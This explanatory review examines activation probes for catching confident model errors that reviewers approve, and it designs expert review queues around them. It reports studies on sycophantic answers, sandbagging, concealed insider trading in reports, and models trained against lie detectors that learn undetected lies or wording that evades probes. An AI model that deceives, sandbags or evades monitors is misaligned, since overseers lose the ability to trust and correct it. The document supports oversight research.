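Probes trained on any one type transferred well to the other four. They also transferred to some existing tests in which a model deceives to reach a goal, but scored only about 0.55 on two new datasets.

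One of these contained sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a message from a user who claimed expertise and named a preferred answer. They counted an example as a sycophantic lie if the model dropped its original answer for the user's. For comparison, they used cases where the same user preferred a different answer to the same question and the model kept its original answer.

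In the other dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements then counted as lies because the user expected false ones, which Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted lying. A probe that tracked only factual truth should have ranked these examples backwards and scored close to 0, so a score of 0.55 means the probes tracked neither truth nor this kind of honesty. For finding ordinary errors, this failure matters mainly as a sign that a prompt instruction can disrupt a truth probe.

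The sycophantic answers matter more here because they can turn a reviewer's own mistake into an error that the reviewer and the model's stated confidence both miss. Suppose a manager writes, "I think this contract lets us leave with 30 days' notice. Can you confirm?" The model would have said 90 days without that remark, but now it says 30. Checking the answer against their own judgement won't help the manager, because the answer repeats what they already believed. Something similar may have happened in the earlier clinical trial, where the model agreed with clinicians far more often when it answered second.

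These probes were trained to detect one thing and tested on another, like the near-chance detector in Wen and colleagues' RLHF study. The labels record whether the model gave up its original answer, not whether the new one is wrong, so if the user was right, an answer labeled a "lie" is correct. A correctness probe trained on a mixture of questions with and without user opinions might do better, but the experiment didn't include one.

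Chat training seems to make probes transfer less well. Probes trained on four of the five types of claim scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59, respectively.

Ying and colleagues could predict almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer between two datasets (R² = 0.98). They compared its weights w_A with the weights w_B of a probe trained on the second dataset:

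similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √( w_Aᵀ Σ w_A × w_Bᵀ Σ w_B )

Σ is the covariance of the test activations, which describes how they vary together. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. If the second probe is nearly perfect, a probe whose scores correlate strongly with it will also do well. The measure helps to explain failures after the fact, but a company can't use it to predict whether a probe will work on a new kind of falsehood, because computing w_B requires labels for that falsehood.

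### Broader training and selected directions

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets together, it did about as well on each, including the sycophantic answers, as a probe trained on that dataset alone. So there is a direction that works for all of them, but training on a single dataset doesn't find it. Training on combined datasets is therefore promising for anyone who can list the kinds of falsehood they expect and collect examples of each.

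This evidence is less reassuring about falsehoods that nobody has listed, because the test examples, though new, came from the same datasets as the training examples. Ying and colleagues warn that coverage is never guaranteed. They cite a better test of broad training by Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well to other tasks, while probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy.

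*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, reports AUROCs of 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. More varied training data didn't help. The detectors are language models fine-tuned to output whether a lie occurred, so they differ from probes for ordinary errors in both method and target.

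Another proposal is to keep the training data but restrict what the probe can use from the model's activations. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, a workshop paper at the ICML machine learning conference, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained deception probes on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested the probes on other kinds of deception, including sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, and concealing insider trading in a report.

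They first found the 100 principal components of the training activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. For each component, a language model read the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. It described the contrast between them and rated how likely that contrast was to carry over to other settings. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that got the top rating twice, and trained the probe on those alone:

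| Test | Probe on full activations | Components chosen by the language model | Components chosen using test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The choice in the third column used no data from the new tests but closed 78% of the gap on the insider trading report and 25% on sandbagging. The last column shows what selection could achieve with labels from the test, so it is a target rather than a usable method. On a third test, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

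The original probe seems to have relied on features specific to the role-playing scenarios. Keeping only its components with the largest weights brought no improvement, so a strong signal in the training data doesn't necessarily transfer. These results come from one model and one training set, and they concern deception. Nobody seems to have tried the method on ordinary errors, though it doesn't require the falsehood to be deliberate.

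Training on unlabelled examples from the new task looks less promising. In the quirky models, contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap on hard questions when trained on easy ones, but only 15% when trained on all questions.

Broader training and better selection can't add a signal that the activations lack. On lists of five cities, a linear probe with the right labels reached about 0.75, so a perfect transfer method would improve on 0.6 but probably wouldn't go much beyond 0.75.

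### Why difficulty matters most

The four shifts differ in how easily someone can get new labels:

| Shift | Where the labels could come from |
|---|---|
| New subject | A specialist checks a few hundred outputs |
| New wording | A program rephrases or translates examples that already have labels |
| New kind of falsehood | Researchers provoke it deliberately, once someone has thought of it |
| Harder task | Slow and costly checks, and sometimes nobody can check reliably |

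Probes are most needed for outputs that are difficult or impossible for people to label. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* points out that research has the same problem. To measure whether a probe works on questions that experts can't answer, the researchers would need the answers, so they had to build an artificial version of the problem.

Shared misses probably occur mostly on harder tasks, because the model makes more errors there and reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a model produces 1,000 easy outputs and 1,000 hard ones. It gets 5% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones wrong, always with high confidence. Reviewers approve 10% of the easy errors and half of the hard ones. That makes 5 shared misses on the easy outputs and 150 on the hard ones.

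Now add a probe trained on easy outputs, where its AUROC is 0.95. With bell-shaped scores and a false-alarm rate of 10% on each group, it would catch the following:

| AUROC on hard outputs | Easy shared misses caught | Hard shared misses caught | Share of all shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (no loss) | 4 of 5 | 128 of 150 | 85% |
| 0.79 (as in the quirky models) | 4 of 5 | 67 of 150 | 46% |
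| 0.60 (as in the counting task) | 4 of 5 | 27 of 150 | 20% |

The error rates and approval rates are invented, and the two lower AUROCs come from experiments on other kinds of error. But a test on easy outputs would show a detection rate of about 85% in all three cases, and the rates would differ only on the outputs that nobody had labelled.

The calculation is also optimistic in assuming that someone can set a separate cut-off for hard outputs, which requires hard examples known to be correct. If the probe gives all hard outputs higher error scores, a cut-off chosen on easy outputs will flag far too many correct answers.

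Some hard tasks have reliable labels, such as writing programs that come with tests, or forecasting events whose outcomes are now known. A team could use such tasks to measure how quickly its probe gets worse as tasks get harder, by training it on the easiest quarter and testing it on each harder quarter. A steep decline would be a good reason not to trust the probe on tasks harder than the labelled ones, but a gentle decline would be weaker evidence in its favour, because the signal can fail abruptly. In the counting task, it was almost perfect with two cities and had largely broken down with three.

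## How would a probe be used to choose outputs for expert review?

A company can look for shared misses by adding a probe to the filters it already has. Outputs the model says it is unsure about go to an expert, and an ordinary reviewer rejects some of the others. All the shared misses are among the remaining outputs, which the model was confident about and the reviewer approved. The company scores these with the probe and sends experts as many of the highest-scoring ones as they have time to check, along with a small random sample of the rest. It releases the others.

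Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs and 1,000 of them are wrong. With the joint miss rate of 46% from the earlier example, 460 of these errors are shared misses. Suppose 8,000 right outputs are also confident and approved. The group then contains 8,460 outputs, and 5.4% of them are wrong. Here is what two probes would do with this group, each with a false-alarm rate of 10%:

| | Probe that detects 70% | Probe that detects 15% |
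|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged | 1,122 | 869 |
| Shared misses among them | 322 | 69 |
| Shared misses in a random audit of the same size | 61 | 47 |
| Share of flagged outputs that are wrong | 29% | 8% |
| Shared misses not flagged | 138 | 391 |

The better probe finds about five times as many errors as a random audit, but the weaker one finds only 22 more than the audit, which hardly justifies 869 expert reviews.

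Checking 1,122 outputs would take one expert about a year at 109 minutes per review, the estimate given earlier for GDPval tasks. Most companies would have to stop sooner, so the order of review matters. If the scores follow bell curves, the 200 outputs with the highest scores from the better probe would include about 130 shared misses, compared with about 18 in the weaker probe's top 200 and about 11 in a random 200.

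### A test of a review queue

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) tested a similar queue without human reviewers. Alves and Vermeersch trained a probe on Gemma-2-2B, a very small open model, and released an answer automatically if the probe's score passed a cut-off. The other answers would go to a person. Nearly all of the 10,705 test questions came from SQuAD, where a supplied passage contains the answer, and the model got 81% right.

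With the cut-off set so that 95% of released answers were right, the probe could release 62% of all answers, while no other method tested could release more than 23%. The AUROCs were closer, at 0.88 for the probe and 0.80 for the next best methods, because AUROC averages over the whole ranking, while the 95% target depends on how many errors are mixed in with the answers that look safest. Of the answers the probe sent to review, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers.

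Almost all of the model's ratings of its own answers passed a cut-off of 0.5, so the result mostly concerns answers that it stated with at least moderate confidence. But a reviewer with the passage could have caught many of the errors, so they aren't necessarily ones that both stated confidence and human reviewers would miss.

The other 164 questions came from TruthfulQA, whose wrong options are common misconceptions, which are closer to the errors that people and models share. On these questions, the probe had an AUROC of only 0.62, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.70. If its scores are bell-shaped, that means a detection rate of about 20% at a false-alarm rate of 10%, much closer to the weaker probe in the example. However, only 653 of about 88,000 training questions came from TruthfulQA, so a probe trained on more misconceptions might do better.

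### Measuring detection within the group

A probe's AUROC over all outputs can hide the difference between a useful queue and a nearly useless one. Suppose probe X has an AUROC of 0.80 on every kind of error. Probe Y has an AUROC of 0.57 on the 460 shared misses and 0.99 on the other 540 errors, which low confidence or the reviewer already catches. If both probes score all right outputs alike, they compare as follows at a false-alarm rate of 10%:

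| | Probe X | Probe Y |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC over all outputs | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Errors flagged, out of 1,000 | 464 | 597 |
| Shared misses flagged, out of 460 | 213 | 69 |

Probe Y scores higher in a test on all errors, but it flags only a third as many shared misses. The company therefore has to measure the detection rate among confident, approved outputs. The labels for these outputs have to come from experts who have no time limit, or who can use references, searches or tests. Reviewers' verdicts can't provide the labels, because reviewers approved every output in this group.

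Even these experts will miss some errors, and the probe may miss the same ones. Suppose the experts overlook 100 of the 138 shared misses that the better probe fails to flag. The company would then count 360 shared misses instead of 460, and the probe's detection rate would appear to be 89% instead of 70%.

Web search helps but isn't fully reliable. For *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Claude Sonnet 4 used web search to label names, dates and other entities. In a test with planted errors, it found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

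An audit may also find too few errors to estimate a probe's detection rate precisely. Suppose experts check all the outputs that the better probe flags, and 300 of the 7,338 that it doesn't. They should find about six errors in the 300. The 95% interval for the error rate would be about 0.9% to 4.3%, so the unflagged outputs could contain 68 to 315 shared misses, and the probe's detection rate could be between 51% and 83%. For the weaker probe, the same audit would typically give a detection-rate interval of 10% to 23%. Auditing 300 unflagged outputs is therefore enough to tell these two probes apart, but not to distinguish a detection rate of 60% from one of 75%. Checking 1,200 would narrow the better probe's interval to about 61% to 77%.

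Because errors are rare among the unflagged outputs, mistaken labels can outnumber them. If the experts wrongly rejected 5% of correct outputs, they would add about 15 false errors to the six real ones. A second expert should therefore check every error found in the audit.

The company also needs to repeat the random audit, because a cut-off that worked last month may not suit this month's questions. Alves and Vermeersch applied their probe to six new datasets without changing its cut-off of 0.5. The share of accepted answers that were right fell from 95% to 88%, although the probe still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Even with a new cut-off chosen on the new data, it could accept only 21% of answers if 95% of those had to be right. Reviewers who checked only flagged outputs would miss the additional errors among accepted answers, so Alves and Vermeersch recommend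 that people also review some high-confidence answers.

### What the expert still has to do

Even with the better probe, 71% of the flags in the example are false alarms, so an expert who finds a flagged output convincing has good reason to approve it. If experts recognised only half of the 322 flagged errors and wrongly rejected 5% of the flagged outputs that were correct, they would stop 161 errors and reject 40 correct outputs.

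The expert needs something the first reviewer didn't have, such as more time, the original sources, or tests to run. Working out an answer before reading the model's probably also helps, since people correct fewer of a model's errors after seeing its answers.

A probe that could point to the mistake would save the expert time. A single score for a whole legal memo doesn't show whether the problem is a citation, a date or the argument. The probes in *Real-Time Detection* score every token, so the expert can start with the most suspicious names, dates and citations. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe separated fabricated entities from real ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. This works for details that someone can look up, but a faulty argument may contain no false detail to highlight. Finding the faulty step in long reasoning seems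 to be harder. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, even a probe trained for that task didn't beat a rule based on length.

A probe also doesn't provide a reliable way to correct answers automatically, so for now someone still has to find the right answer. Roy and colleagues tried to correct wrong answers by shifting the activations along a direction derived from their probe's training data. None of the wrong answers became right at any of the six strengths they tested on seven models. However, they applied the shift at only one layer and one position, and Simhi and colleagues had some success with a different method, so this result doesn't show that such corrections are impossible.

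The order of review might also depend on how easy each error is to correct. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a queue of 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, with time to review 144. Half of the answers contained planted errors. When the answers were ranked by estimated risk of error, nearly all of the 144 selected were wrong, but only about 43 had an obvious correction, such as replacing a number with the one in the source table. When the ranking also included severity and ease of correction, about 102 of the selected answers had an obvious correction.

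That simulation involved no people and used fixed rules to decide which errors were correctable. The second ranking also left every exaggerated claim unreviewed, which is a serious side effect. Reviewers may approve those errors most readily, since no single number or name is wrong. To catch errors that both stated confidence and reviewers miss, it seems safer to rank outputs by how likely an error is and how much harm it would do, and to give reviewers more time for the hard cases.

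### Other ways to choose what experts check

Suppose the company has enough expert time for a fixed number of reviews. It can choose the outputs in several ways, which differ in their computing cost and in the errors they tend to miss:

| Method | Extra work per output | Shared misses it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | None | No particular kind, but it finds few of any kind |
| Token probability | Almost none | Errors that the model considers likely, such as "Chicago" |
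| Probe | Very little, once someone has labelled the training data | Errors with activations like those of right answers |
| Repeated sampling | Several more answers | Errors that the model repeats |
| Second model's critique | At least one more model run | Errors that both models make |
| Retrieval-based checking | Sometimes dozens of searches | Errors that the sources repeat or don't cover |

Repeated sampling fails almost completely to detect errors that a model repeats consistently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters repeated in all 15 extra samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because the correct answers used for comparison sometimes varied, while the errors almost never did. Probes trained on the same kind of question had AUROCs of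 0.75 to 0.86, so they were detecting more than variation between samples.

Adding a second model raised the AUROCs further, to between 0.81 and 0.93. The researchers gave the answer to another open model, read that model's activations with a second probe, and combined the two scores. This may have helped partly because different models often repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen repeated one.

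This is more encouraging for errors that only one model makes than for misconceptions that both models share with people. If nine in ten repeated errors don't recur in a second model, many of them probably aren't widespread misconceptions, and reviewers might not share them. The experiment didn't include reviewers, so it can't show whether the second model helps find errors that reviewers approve.

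A second model can also introduce new errors if its answers replace the first model's. Of the 1,218 prompts in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), the second model, Gemma 4 31B, was right on only 37 that the first model got wrong, and wrong on 100 that the first model got right. Even a perfect rule for choosing which prompts to hand over could have raised accuracy by only 3 percentage points. This is a reason to send an output to an expert when the second model disagrees with it, rather than automatically accept the second model's answer.

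Retrieval-based checking is useful because its evidence comes from outside both the model and the reviewer. A search for Obama's birthplace would turn up Honolulu even if both had thought it was Chicago. But a long answer can contain many claims, each of which may need several searches. A token-level probe could reduce the number of searches by picking out suspicious names and dates, so that only those are checked and any conflicts between the answer and the search results go to an expert.

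Probes have been used for other purposes as a first filter that needs little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes earlier work in which a probe screened for misuse before a language-model classifier that needs more compute. The paper reports that one such system achieved most of the classifier's performance with little more compute than the probe. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses a similar arrangement to find high-stakes conversations. These tasks don't require deciding whether a convincing answer is true, so the savings may not carry over.

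Combining the probe with a second check should find more errors than raising the probe's threshold to select the same number of outputs. Suppose a second model reads the 1,122 outputs flagged by the better probe, 322 of which are shared misses, and objects to half of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. Experts would then receive 241 outputs, including 161 shared misses. The 241 outputs with the highest probe scores would include about 148, so adding the second model would find about 13 more. This assumes that the second model's objections are unrelated to the probe's scores among right outputs and among wrong ones.

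### When the company can't read the activations

Many companies use closed models, whose developers don't give customers access to activations. The developer could run a correctness probe and return its score with each answer, but the customer would still need to test the score on its own work.

Alves and Vermeersch tried classifiers that use only the passage, question and answer. The classifiers' AUROC of 0.80 matched that of token probability, which some closed models don't return either. At the 95% target, the classifiers could release 9% to 23% of answers, compared with 62% for the probe. On the six new datasets, they could release almost none, even with new cut-offs.

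Another option is to run the closed model's answer through an open model and probe the open model's activations. *Real-Time Detection* found that probes trained on one model could detect fabricated entities in other models' outputs. This loses any trace of how the closed model produced the answer, but that loss may matter less than one would expect. In one test in *Too Consistent to Detect*, on science questions that Qwen2.5-7B repeatedly got wrong, the researchers varied the second model:

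| Second model | First model's probe | Second model's probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.825 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.825 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

With Qwen2.5-72B, the best combination did not use the first model's probe. This may be because the larger models had more of the relevant knowledge. If so, their probes provided a second opinion rather than detecting the first model's faulty computation. The same approach would probably help less with a closed model with more knowledge than any open model available to the company.

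For clinical work, Amoei and colleagues suggest warning signs that don't require activations, including unsupported citations, unusual cases, and answers that change between runs. These signs could help select some of the outputs for review, but a model's confident misconception about a common condition might show none of them.

### Training on the experts' corrections

Once experts have corrected the flagged outputs, a developer may want to train the model on the corrections. This can make the probe less useful, because the model will make fewer of the errors the probe catches but will still make the ones it misses.

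In the example, experts correct the 322 shared misses that the better probe flags. The other 138 keep the label "approved", so training may even reward them. Suppose training removes 90% of the flagged misses and none of the others. A similar batch would then contain 170 shared misses, and the probe would flag only 32 of them. Its detection rate would fall from 70% to 19%, even though the probe and the remaining errors hadn't changed. The model would be much better overall, but the probe would no longer add much to a random audit.

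*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) tested this kind of selective review in training. It sent responses flagged by a lie detector to expensive labellers and trained a model on the resulting preferences. The trained model lied much more often when the detector caught fewer lies during labelling.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters, using a linear probe as the detector and simulated labellers. Responses the probe flagged went to an expensive labeller, who usually preferred the truth, and the rest went to a cheap one, who usually preferred a lie. When the cut-off was set to catch 99% of lies in the labelling data, 34% of the trained 1-billion-parameter model's responses were undetected lies, compared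 with 14% for the largest model.

The detector was less practical when it was trained on a different dataset. For Qwen models, catching 90% of lies then required wrongly flagging more than 30% of truthful responses. In the review-queue example, a 30% false-alarm rate would send experts 2,400 correct outputs instead of 800.

These models learned from data in which lying could be rewarded, so the rates don't apply to ordinary errors. But the simulated cheap labeller resembles a reviewer who approves convincing mistakes, and the risk of rewarding whatever the probe misses exists even without an intention to deceive.

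Training can also change the activations or teach the model to write in ways that get low error scores, especially if the developer uses the probe's score directly as a reward. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probe scores this way to train Gemma-3-12B. One set of probes flagged claims that might be false, and another supplied the reward for withdrawing or correcting them. The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the model making fewer hallucinations in the first place, and most of the rest came from corrections it made when the probes flagged a claim.

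To limit the risk of the model learning to evade the probes, Prasad and colleagues computed the rewards from the original model's activations, which training couldn't change. The model could still learn wording that scores well but isn't true. A developer can check for this by keeping the randomly audited outputs out of the training data, drawing a new random sample after each round of training, and measuring the probe's detection rate again.
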